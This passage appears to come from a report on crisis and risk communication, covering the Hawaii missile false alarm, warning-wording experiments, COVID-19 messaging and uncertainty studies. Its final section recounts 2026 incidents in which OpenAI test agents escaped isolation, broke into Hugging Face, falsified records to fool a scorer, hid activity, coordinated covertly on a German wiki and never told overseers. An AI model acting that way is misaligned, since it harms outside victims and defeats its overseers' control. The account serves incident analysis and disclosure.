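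Officials who believe that warnings cause panic can end up withholding useful things, such as the potassium iodide at Three Mile Island. Officials worried about public alarm again in 2026, when they had to warn about encryption. The Hawaii alert suggests that they should worry at least as much about people who disbelieve a warning or do not know how to act on it.

But fear can do harm without causing panic. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, analysed 1.2 million posts by 14,830 people who probably lived in Hawaii. The anxiety expressed in these posts rose by 3.4 per cent every 15 minutes until the phone correction, or about 9 per cent over the 38 minutes, according to UC Irvine (2019). For some people it remained high for at least two days. Some people had seen corrections on Twitter but did not know whether to believe them.

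### Experiments on the wording of warnings

Before the Hawaii alert, Jeannette Sutton, Michele Wood, Hamilton Bean and others had studied how to word warnings on phones. *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices* (Bean, Liu and colleagues, 2014) described eight experiments with 2,012 volunteers online and 155 in a laboratory, who read warnings about imaginary disasters, including a tsunami, a gunman and a release of radiation. The researchers measured how well people understood each message, how much they believed it, whether they felt it applied to them, and how inclined they were to mill before acting.

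Researchers studied messages of three lengths, matching the limits at the time for phone alerts (90 characters), Twitter posts (140) and the text fields of broadcast alerts (1,380). The longest messages worked best. The others were too short to change what people already believed about a hazard, and left people relying on others for information.

To find out which parts mattered, the researchers wrote a 1,380-character warning that gave its source, the hazard, the place, the time and the action to take. They compared it with five versions that each left out one of these. The table combines the results with findings from their other experiments, their interviews and their survey after a flood in Boulder, Colorado.

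| Part of the warning | Finding | Hawaii phone alert |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Affected understanding and belief in short messages; familiar local sources may work best | None |
| Hazard | With action, one of the two most important parts | Ballistic missile |
| Place | "In this area" was unclear; a map helped if it showed the reader's own position | Hawaii |
| Time | People needed to know when to act, not when the alert expired | "Immediate" |
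| Action | Reduced milling, as did naming the hazard; people needed to know how to do it | Take shelter, with no explanation of how |

Putting the source first and the action second worked slightly better in 90-character messages. In 1,380-character messages, putting the hazard second seemed to work better.

The Hawaii phone alert was 88 characters long, including 20 for "THIS IS NOT A DRILL." Naming the source would have been a better use of those 20 characters if it had helped people check the alert. The television version named Pacific Command and told people indoors to stay away from windows and drivers to pull over. The FCC had decided in 2016 to raise the limit for phone alerts to 360 characters, but none of the studies the National Academies reviewed had tested that length.

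People who read about an imaginary tsunami can report only what they think they would do. The Boulder survey is a useful check because the flood was real. About a third of people were already following local media before the first phone alert, and almost half were within 15 minutes after it. More than a quarter of those who received an alert did not think it was meant for them. People who were more frightened were no quicker to check the news or avoid flooded areas, so frightening people more may not make them act sooner.

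### When there is nothing obvious to do

People can climb to high ground to escape a tsunami, hide from a gunman and go indoors to avoid radiation. In many AI incidents, the public would have no similar way to protect themselves. For example, if a lab announced that one of its models had copied itself to unknown computers, most people could do nothing useful.

The experiments cannot show how people would respond to that announcement. People milled more when the researchers removed the instructions from a warning, but those instructions described an action that people could have taken. The result suggests that people might also search for longer if no action existed, but they might instead ignore the news or do something unhelpful, such as withdrawing all their money. The project also concentrated on threats due within an hour, whereas a dangerous AI model or a weakness in software could remain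 a problem for months.

The reactions in Hawaii may be a closer guide, because some people thought sheltering from a nuclear missile was pointless. One Twitter user asked what shelter there was for a missile. DeYoung and colleagues found some fatalism among their respondents. A golfer who thought escape was impossible stayed where he was and recorded a last message for his family. A lab with no protective action to recommend could still tell people that they don't need to do anything yet and when to expect more information. The experiments did not test such instructions.

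### Trust after a false alarm

Evidence is mixed on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. After the Hawaii alert, some people in the DeYoung survey no longer trusted their local government to handle emergencies. Respondents also said they would be more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a missile warning, so some of the loss of trust may have been specific to missile alerts.

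Tornado records provide stronger evidence of harm from false alarms because they include deaths. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings had been false. Other differences between areas could explain some of this, although Simmons and Sutter adjusted for many of them.

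However, DeYoung told the University of Georgia that disaster research generally finds that people do not disregard warnings because of earlier false alarms. An accident in September 2019, twenty months after the missile alert, fits this view. Police training set off emergency sirens on Oahu, Hawaii's most populous island. Residents were frightened and confused, so at least some of them still took a warning seriously.

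These findings are compatible if people forgive one false alarm but gradually learn to ignore frequent ones. The speed of the correction may also matter. Three days after the Hawaii alert, NHK mistakenly told about 300,000 users of its news service that North Korea appeared to have launched a missile. It corrected the report within five minutes, and the public reaction was much milder than in Hawaii. But NHK's alert also reached fewer people, so the quick correction may explain only part of the difference.

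## The arrival of COVID-19, 2020

People in Hawaii had minutes to decide whether a threat was real, but with COVID-19 people had about ten weeks. Health workers outside China could read about an unexplained illness in Wuhan in the first days of January 2020, and the outbreak was regular news in Europe and North America long before it closed schools there. The closures in March still came as a shock, and governments were unready too. The *Module 2 Report* of the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, found that none of the country's four governments had planned for a lockdown.

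### Two months of headlines, then one evening

On 2 January, ProMed, a service that warns health workers of emerging diseases, reported that the World Health Organization (WHO) was in touch with Beijing about a mystery virus, as BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* recounts. Scientists had the first genome sequence on 3 January and released it on 10 January, according to *Chapter 1* of the British government's technical report on the pandemic.

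Public attention came in bursts. *Evidence from internet search data shows information-seeking responses to news of local COVID-19 cases* (Bento, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) examined what Americans searched for on Google after their state announced its first case. Searches for "coronavirus" rose by about 36 per cent the next day and fell back to their earlier level within a week or two, although the virus was still spreading. Searches about quarantine or school closures did not jump, which suggests that few people were asking yet how the disease would affect their own lives.

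Researchers at Louisiana's state university were running a study of food preferences from 3 to 12 March, and added questions about the virus. *Perceived vulnerability to COVID-19 infection from event attendance* reports that expectations of a national crisis rose with the number of confirmed cases, while concern about catching the virus at campus events rose more slowly. By 12 March, 89 per cent of respondents expected a public health crisis and 65 per cent were concerned about campus events. A healthy student could reasonably expect a national crisis and still think one evening's event fairly safe, so the gap is not necessarily a mistake.

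For many Americans, COVID-19 became sudden news on the evening of Wednesday 11 March. The WHO had called the outbreak a pandemic that day. Within about an hour that evening, President Trump announced a ban on most travel from Europe, the actor Tom Hanks said he was infected, and the National Basketball Association suspended its season. Pew Research Center found that 89 per cent of Americans were following news of the virus fairly or very closely that week.

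Greenberg could ask Californians when they had heard that Kennedy had been shot because the news was about a single event. Asked the same question about COVID-19, most people would have said January or February, weeks before they understood what the virus meant for them. There was a similar gap between hearing the news and grasping its scale with Sputnik in 1957. With COVID-19, the gap was partly due to the way case numbers grew.

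### How 100 cases become 100,000

New infections in the United States were more than doubling every three days in the week of 10 to 16 March, according to Ciancio, Kämpfen and colleagues (2020), in *Know your epidemic, know your response*. If cases double every d days, the number after t days is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

where N₀ is the number at the start. With 100 cases and a doubling time of three days, a month contains ten doublings, and 2 multiplied by itself ten times is 1,024. The table compares this with the guess of someone who sees 100 cases become 200 in three days and expects another 100 every three days after that.

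| Day | Cases if they double every three days | Cases if 100 are added every three days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 |
| 15 | 3,200 | 600 |
| 27 | 51,200 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 102,400 | 1,100 |

The two forecasts agree for the first three days. Halfway through the month, the faster one has reached only 3 per cent of its final figure, and half of its growth comes in the last three days. No epidemic grows this way for long, because people change their behaviour or become immune, but the early growth looks harmless for long enough to mislead people.

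Reported cases also lag behind infections. If infections double every three days and a test result reflects an infection from nine days earlier, there are now eight times as many infections as the count shows, even if every infected person eventually gets a test.

Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, measured how Americans perceived the growth in cases in the second half of March. They first asked people to guess the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. The guesses rose in nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so people underestimated the growth over the period by 46 per cent. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did, which the researchers connect with President Trump's remarks at the time.

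In a second study, some participants first read three sentences warning that many people forget that the virus's spread speeds up, and that cases were doubling every three days. Compared with people who had not read the warning, their guesses curved upwards more and they supported social distancing more. In a third, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then forecast the number 15 days ahead. Those who had to work it out in three-day steps gave final estimates 173 per cent higher than those who guessed in one go. They also supported distancing and a lockdown more. Both differences in support were statistically significant, but participants answered straight after the exercise, so the studies do not show how long the effect lasted.

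Knowing that people underestimate such growth seems to help less. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, participants predicted case numbers and said how they thought others would do. When growth was expressed as a daily rate, 83 per cent thought other people would guess too low, but participants still guessed too low themselves. Doubling times reduced the error. The three sentences in the second Lammers study may also have helped because of the doubling time rather than the warning, but that study gave people both and cannot separate their effects.

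An AI lab could face the same problem if an agent were copying itself between computers, or if attackers were sharing a newly found weakness. "Forty machines affected" would sound like a small incident. The lab would inform people better by saying how fast the number was doubling, if it knew.

### What British ministers knew in February

The UK makes a good case study because its inquiry has published many of the government's own messages and papers. Scientific advice reached ministers mainly through the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which first met about the virus on 22 January. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired it with Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England.

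Some advisers were worried early. Whitty's deputy, Jonathan Van-Tam, was "seriously concerned" in January, according to Lott-Lavigna (2023, *Jonathan Van-Tam was 'seriously concerned' by Covid threat in January 2020*). Whitty defended the decision not to act on that concern. Graham Medley, another scientific adviser, told the inquiry it was clear in February that the National Health Service (NHS) would be overwhelmed, and that civil servants would have known of these fears (BBC News, *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*).

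Hallett found that all four governments knew that up to 80 per cent of the population would catch the virus in the "reasonable worst case". That is more than 50 million people, and if one in a hundred of them had died, there would have been over half a million deaths. Ministers may have found it easy to treat this as the most extreme possibility, rather than as a forecast of what would happen if nobody did anything.

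Ministers were reassuring in public. On 23 January the health secretary, Matt Hancock, told the House of Commons that the UK was "ready to respond appropriately", according to Guernsey Press' *Timeline of the battle with coronavirus* (2021). On 1 March the prime minister, Boris Johnson, visited a laboratory and praised the country's "state of the art testing facilities", according to a critical diary of that month in Byline Times (2021). The next day he chaired the government's emergency committee on the virus for the first time, after missing its first five meetings. He then told people to expect thousands of cases and to wash their hands for as long as it takes to sing "Happy Birthday" twice.

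The UK Covid-19 Inquiry took a very different view of the testing. According to its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, capacity was so limited that ministers could not see how far the virus was spreading. The inquiry also criticised "misleading assurances" from the health department and a general belief that the country was well prepared.

Hancock gave some of those assurances inside government. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) describes how the health secretary told Downing Street that his department was managing the crisis effectively, an assurance that turned out to be unjustified. Vallance said Hancock tended to say things "too enthusiastically too early" and then had to backtrack. Hancock denied misleading colleagues and said that nobody had raised the matter at the time. Colleagues began to have doubts only in April, so they had largely believed the assurances for the first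 three months. Pennsylvania's officials also believed Met Ed's early assurances in 1979, but they learned within hours that those were unjustified.

### Waiting for certainty

A book extract among the evidence of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) describes tension between Vallance and Whitty in the early weeks over "waiting and wading in". The case for waiting was reasonable because restrictions do harm, early reports from a new outbreak are often wrong, and people would soon stop listening to a government that acted on every alarm. But according to the same extract, a country that falls behind an epidemic curve will find it extraordinarily hard to get ahead again.

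Waiting was a problem because certainty depended on tests the country could not do. From 24 January, the government prepared information sheets for ministers, which at first contained few figures and little analysis. A basic dashboard replaced them on 16 March, and a more sophisticated version followed on 24 March, the day after the government announced the lockdown.

Whitty told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that officials had reports of only 590 cases and 10 deaths by about 12 March. He said people could not conceive how quickly exponential growth would turn small numbers into very large ones. If cases doubled every three days, 590 would become about 600,000 in a month. By 13 March it was also clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than earlier estimates. If it was four times higher, for example, the epidemic was two doublings, or six days, further along than ministers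 had thought.

The government announced advisory restrictions on 16 March and a compulsory lockdown on 23 March. Hallett called February "a lost month" and concluded that the lockdown might have been shorter, or conceivably unnecessary, if the advisory measures had come sooner. Modelling cited in the report suggests that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48 per cent, or about 23,000.

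That is less than simple doubling would suggest. Cases that double every three days multiply by five in a week, so at that rate stopping them a week earlier would prevent four-fifths of the deaths. Cases were probably growing more slowly in the final week because people had already begun to avoid one another, especially after 16 March. If so, each day of delay probably caused the most deaths before 16 March.

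### The reversal of advice on masks

On 29 February the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, posted on Twitter that people should stop buying masks. He wrote that masks were not effective in protecting the general public, and that a shortage would endanger health workers and their communities.

The two reasons can be reconciled, though they sound contradictory because hospitals would not need masks that did nothing. A nurse who wears a well-fitted mask beside infected patients all day gains more from it than a shopper who wears a loose one. But this means that masks are less useful to the public, which is a weaker claim than saying they do not work.

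On 3 April the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised Americans to wear cloth face coverings in shops and other places where they could not keep their distance, citing recent studies showing that people without symptoms could pass on the virus. The WHO made a similar change on 5 June. Later that month Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known expert on infectious diseases, told the news site TheStreet that officials had earlier worried about masks running short.

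New evidence justified much of the change. If people who feel well can infect others, everyone has a reason to cover their face, whether or not the covering protects the wearer. Cloth coverings also did not use up hospital supplies. However, Hancock had already acknowledged the possibility of silent spread. On 27 January, when he asked people returning from Wuhan to isolate for 14 days even if they had no symptoms, he said officials could not be completely certain that such people did not spread the virus, according to Guernsey Press.

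In February, officials could have asked people to leave masks for hospitals, admitted that nobody yet knew whether masks would help the public, and said that the advice might change. This would have relied on people's willingness to go without masks for the sake of nurses, and some would have bought them anyway. But many bought masks after Adams's message too, and officials would not have had to reverse the more honest advice.

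It is hard to tell how much the reversal on masks reduced trust in the CDC. In polls by KFF, an American health research organisation, the share of people who trusted the CDC for information about the virus fell from 83 per cent in April 2020 to 67 per cent in September. The fall was steepest among Republicans, and the president was openly disputing the CDC's advice on other matters in those months, so the reversal was at most one of several causes.

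Germany's public health institute also changed its advice on masks that April. *An anchor in troubled times* reports that trust in science there rose sharply when the pandemic began, then fell by a smaller amount between April and November. Surveys in several other countries found a similar rise, though some soon recorded declines. People can evidently forgive scientists for changing their minds, at least in the early months of an emergency. These surveys did not measure whether people forgive officials who overstated their case.

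### Experiments on admitting uncertainty

Officials often leave out their doubts because they expect to lose trust by admitting them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues ran four online experiments with 4,249 people, and a fifth on the BBC News website, to test whether communicating uncertainty reduces trust (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

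In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, the number of tigers left in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of a range, a third group read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated how uncertain the figure seemed and how much they trusted it and the people who produced it.

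The later experiments varied the wording, the size of the range and the topic, including migration, on which British opinion is divided. The table gives the combined results of all four experiments, in standard deviations relative to people who saw only the figure.

| Reaction | Numerical range | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
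| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

If trust follows a bell curve, a drop of 0.55 means that about 71 per cent of people who saw only the figure trusted it more than the average person who read the statement in words. For the numerical range, the share is 56 per cent, where 50 would mean no effect. People who disliked immigration already trusted the migration figures less, but they reacted to the uncertainty the same way everyone else did. Adding only "estimated" or "around" did not reduce trust, because readers did not notice that the word meant anything.

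The experiment with the BBC ran in a real article on 15 October 2019. Some of the 1,531 readers who answered saw an unemployment rate of 3.9 per cent, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The second group thought the figure was slightly less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the unemployment test with COVID-19 statistics on 10,519 people and found nearly the same result. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source. Older studies had more mixed results. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of the field, describes research on environmental health risks in which 25 to 49 per cent of people took a range as a sign of honesty and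 competence, and 8 to 20 per cent took it as a sign of the opposite.

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans for *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020). They varied how much uncertainty people read about in projections from pandemic models, whether earlier projections had proved wrong, and which politicians were criticising the science. Emphasising uncertainty reduced trust in some of the experiments. Playing it down raised short-term support for science-based policies, but a later reversal in the projections weakened that gain and could leave trust lower. Criticism from Democrats did more damage than criticism from Republicans, perhaps because people expected it from Republicans.

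The two sets of experiments disagree less than they seem to. Van der Bles and colleagues studied facts about the present, for which statisticians could give a narrow range. Kreps and Kriner studied forecasts, which are more open to political attack and can publicly turn out to be wrong. Only Kreps and Kriner looked at what happens when the figure changes, which is when sounding confident can damage trust. A study that measures trust a minute after people read a statement will tend to overstate the benefit of confidence.

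In the first hours of a crisis, a lab that does not know how many systems an agent entered may have no range to give. It can then only state its uncertainty in words, the form that reduced trust most in these experiments. Bounds such as "at least 3 and at most 40, because the agent had access to 40" might work better, but none of these studies tested them.

### The CDC's own guidance

The CDC had a manual for this situation, *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication*, which it began work on after someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001. The manual has six principles: be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect. It tells officials to say what they do not know and how they are finding out, to avoid over-reassuring people, and to give the public something useful to do. This is close to Sandman's advice after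 Three Mile Island.

Nancy Messonnier, who led the CDC's work on respiratory diseases, followed the manual well. On 25 February she told reporters that the virus would spread in the United States, though it was unclear when, and that it might severely disrupt everyday life. Share prices fell. The next day President Trump said that the country's 15 cases would soon be "close to zero", and put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of the response. The CDC's regular press briefings stopped in March and the White House became the main source of federal information, so the CDC was no longer in a position to follow the manual it had written.

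The advice on masks broke the rule about being right, though it arguably followed the one about promoting action. The principles can also conflict, since an agency that wants to be first will sometimes be wrong. The manual recommends speaking early and admitting what is not yet known, which works only if the people in charge will tolerate a message that is both frightening and incomplete.

The American manual's principles are a fair standard for judging British ministers, though the ministers had no duty to follow them. They over-reassured the public in January, and in early March they promoted hand-washing, which was useful but tiny beside a worst case of 50 million infections. The slogan "Stay at home" later that month did much better. Communications staff in Downing Street wrote it, and Hallett judged it simple, easily understood and effective at getting people to comply with the first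 lockdown.

The slogan's writers had no input from the NHS or behavioural scientists, and its simple message discouraged some people from seeking medical help when they needed it. Newswav's *Government's 'stay at home' messaging may have cost thousands of lives* reports that an inquiry published in 2026 found that delays in diagnosis and treatment had in some cases led to deaths. Overwhelmed hospitals caused many of those delays, so the slogan was only part of the problem. If someone from the NHS had seen the draft, it would have been easy to add a second line telling people to ring for an ambulance as usual.

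Ministers also repeated that they were "following the science". Hallett found that this gave the false impression that scientists alone were making the decisions, and that some experts received abuse and threats as a result. SAGE could estimate how many people a policy might save, but it was up to ministers to decide how much schooling or income to give up to save them, and to defend that decision.

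### False claims that travelled with the news

In Pew's mid-March survey, 48 per cent of Americans said they had already seen at least some completely made-up news about the virus. People can be wrong about what is made up, so the figure measures their suspicion as much as the amount of false news.

In *Types, Sources, and Claims of COVID-19 Misinformation*, Brennen, Simon and colleagues (2020) examined 225 claims that fact-checkers had rated false or misleading between January and March. Of these, 59 per cent twisted or reused something true, such as a real photograph with a false caption, and 38 per cent were wholly invented. Politicians, celebrities and other prominent people made 20 per cent of the claims, but those claims attracted 69 per cent of the likes, shares and comments in the social media part of the sample.

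The most common subject, found in 39 per cent of the claims, was what public authorities were doing or advising. Rumours on this subject may have spread because official advice was often late or about to change. However, the sample contains only claims that fact-checkers chose to examine, and they may have chosen claims that mentioned governments because those were easier to check.

Many people who share false claims do not really believe them. Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, showed more than 1,700 American adults true and false headlines about the virus. People were much better at telling them apart when asked whether a headline was accurate than when asked whether they would share it. In a second study, some participants first judged the accuracy of one unrelated headline. The gap between their willingness to share true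 and false headlines was nearly three times as large as in the group that skipped this step, where the gap was small. The exercise had only made them think about accuracy before deciding what to share, without teaching them anything new about the virus.

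## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and on a German wiki, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. In May and June, other OpenAI agents had used a dormant German wiki to exchange messages. British ministers knew about the coronavirus in early 2020, but OpenAI did not realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. The public learned about the wiki from outside researchers.

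### Ten days at Hugging Face

To test how well its models could hack, OpenAI switched off some of their usual safeguards and ran them in an environment meant to be isolated. The agents got out and looked for the answers to the test. Between Saturday 11 and Monday 13 July, they took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied some private data, according to a technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

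Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on Thursday 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company attributed the whole attack to an autonomous AI agent system. It advised users to replace their access tokens, the codes that let software log in to an account, and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement.

Hugging Face did not know whose model the agents used. It suggested that the model was either a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable one with no safeguards. Both guesses reasonably but wrongly assumed that a person had sent the agents to attack. Hugging Face had also lost time trying to analyse its records with leading commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the work. It used a downloadable model instead to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions.

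On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later OpenAI's monitoring software flagged unusual activity on its own network. Investigators found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July they contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the logins. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had used them. The programmer Willison (2026) noted in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI found out its agents were behind the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

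| Date | Hugging Face could know | OpenAI could know | The public could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 13 July | Its systems held traces of an intrusion | Its systems held records of what the agents were doing | Nothing |
| 16 July | An AI agent had attacked it | Hugging Face had announced an attack by an AI agent | The same as OpenAI |
| 19 July | No change | Agents were misbehaving on OpenAI's own network | No change |
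| 20 July | The agents were OpenAI's | The agents were its own | No change |
| 21 July | No change | No change | OpenAI's models had attacked during a test |
| 26 August | The full reports | The full reports | How many agents took part, and which warnings OpenAI had missed |

Hugging Face told the public three days after the intrusion ended. OpenAI's alert came eight days after the intrusion began. OpenAI took one day to connect the alert to the intrusion and tell Hugging Face, and one more to tell the public. Most of the ten days between the start of the intrusion and OpenAI's public disclosure therefore passed before OpenAI knew it had anything to disclose. The full technical report came 36 days later.

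For five of those ten days, people could read about the attack but could not find out who was behind it. On 20 July, the day before OpenAI spoke, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described an unidentified attacker. Meanwhile, OpenAI was still running the same hacking test, and its agents were breaking into more of OpenAI's own network.

### Warnings that OpenAI missed

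OpenAI could have acted much earlier. In late May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the hacking test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal service, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They repaired the service and the tests resumed on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

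OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the July episode did not know about the message board the agents had built, or did not see why it mattered. The Federal Aviation Administration had a similar problem on September 11, when the people who could act lacked facts that colleagues elsewhere in the organisation already knew.

The account of these warnings comes from OpenAI. Two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated how the agents had behaved, but OpenAI limited them to the period from 7 to 13 July, and their remit did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation. OpenAI's admissions are fairly credible because they embarrass the company, but there could have been other warnings that it did not list.

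### The wiki: outsiders found it first

The agents on the German wiki had been doing ordinary web research, apparently against a time limit, and left one another answers. They also shared ways of getting around OpenAI's restrictions and hiding their activity. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) uses the researchers' report to date their first posts on DseWiki, a site for German-speaking programmers, to 24 May. A moderator noticed them on 2 June and began deleting pages. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June and created backup pages when they saw the deletions. They stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

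The moderator therefore knew in early June that something was filling the site with odd messages. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, but anyone could have chosen those names, and only OpenAI could check its records to see whether the accounts were its own.

After the Hugging Face attack, a group of researchers searched the web for other signs of stray agents and found the wiki in late August. The group included Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale. Reuters reported the group's findings on Friday 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, 2026), 94 days after the moderator noticed the posts and 74 days after the main activity stopped.

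OpenAI acknowledged the "wiki incident" the next day and said that companies needed to be more open about such behaviour. It did not explain what it had known or why it had waited, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter had told Reuters that OpenAI officials learned of the wiki weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face.

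OpenAI may have known for longer than that. The researchers found that people connected with OpenAI had visited the wiki shortly before the agents stopped, which suggests that some employees knew by about 22 June. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that the company had known before the Hugging Face attack. But employees can stop agents without telling senior managers, and the sighting in late May did not reach the leaders who needed it in July. If news of the wiki also failed to reach the leaders at first, "weeks" could be accurate for them even if other employees had known since June.

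Willison could not see why OpenAI would cover up something that anyone could find on the open web. The likelihood of discovery was a good reason not to attempt a cover-up, but it is only weak evidence that nobody did. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, but that denial does not address whether its officials had known.

OpenAI had also passed up an opportunity to mention the wiki. On 10 August Greg Casar, a member of Congress, asked the company about security incidents involving its models. According to Casar's follow-up letter (2026), OpenAI's reply of 31 August referred in a footnote to "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but did not describe them or say how many there were. Reuters published the story four days after that reply.

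European officials may have heard about the wiki before the public did. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but would not say when (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). If the report arrived before 4 September, OpenAI had notified a regulator without informing the public.

Errors appeared as soon as the story spread. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents, and AI writes the summaries. One entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), dated the start of the activity to May 2023, and another, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), dated it to spring 2024. Anyone who relied on either would have thought OpenAI had hidden the episode for years.

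The name "wiki incident" also proved too narrow. Volunteers kept finding other sites that the agents had used, the first within hours of the report, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

### Rogue agents, a security incident or misalignment?

OpenAI (2026) titled its 21 July statement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". It called the attack unprecedented and described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, but did not use the word "rogue". Some news outlets that used the word attributed it to the company, as in Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026).

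Others thought the models had hardly misbehaved. A week later, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued that this missed the point, because a system that takes its instructions literally and breaks into another company to fulfil them is misaligned. A misaligned system pursues goals or uses methods its developers did not intend.

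The August reports contradicted the claim that the agents did not know. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then continued. Agents often recognised that hacking real companies was not part of their assignment, but most carried on. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that of roughly 1,200 agents, only a handful considered telling OpenAI what was going on, and none did.

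But the reports also give little evidence that the agents were in revolt. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises the findings of METR and Redwood Research, says the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They tried to falsify records of their own actions for the same purpose, and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. "Rogue" is accurate in the sense that nobody directed them, but misleading if readers take it to mean that the agents had ambitions of their own.

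"Security incident" was also accurate, but it left out why the agents behaved as they did. Switching off safeguards in a hacking test helps to explain why they tried to hack. It doesn't explain why the agents on the wiki worked together to cheat and hide it, since their tasks had nothing to do with hacking. Their conduct was much milder, because anyone was allowed to edit the wiki. One expert told Reuters that they had also tried to tamper with the site itself. He considered this attempted hacking, but OpenAI disagreed.

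By late August OpenAI itself was calling the agents' actions misaligned and the incident a "warning shot". In its technical report, OpenAI treated the attack as much as a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Of the three descriptions, misalignment best fits the evidence from both cases, although most readers would need the term explained.

How OpenAI classified each incident also affected who was told about it. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face incident as a security incident, with the usual steps for telling victims and the public. It regarded the wiki incident as an example of misalignment similar to others it had already shared, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A company that sorts incidents by type before deciding whom to tell may therefore tell no one about an incident that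 doesn't clearly fit one type.

The numbers also caused confusion. The July statement mentioned two models, and the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted the 700 agents in the independent review with the "one or two" of earlier accounts. A model is a trained system, and a company can run hundreds of agents on it at once, so both figures could be right. The statement also listed GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use, ahead of the unreleased model, although according to Greenblatt, GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity.

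### Experiments on breaking bad news first

Research on self-disclosure began with mock trials. In *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (1993), Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle asked people to act as jurors in cases where one side had a damaging fact to hide. Some jurors never heard it, some heard it from the opposing lawyer, and some heard it first from the side it hurt. It did less harm when that side raised it first than when the opposing lawyer did.

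Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) applied the idea to companies in *Stealing Thunder*. Participants read about an organisation's crisis that either the organisation or someone else had revealed. They found the organisation more credible and the crisis less severe when the organisation had broken the news itself.

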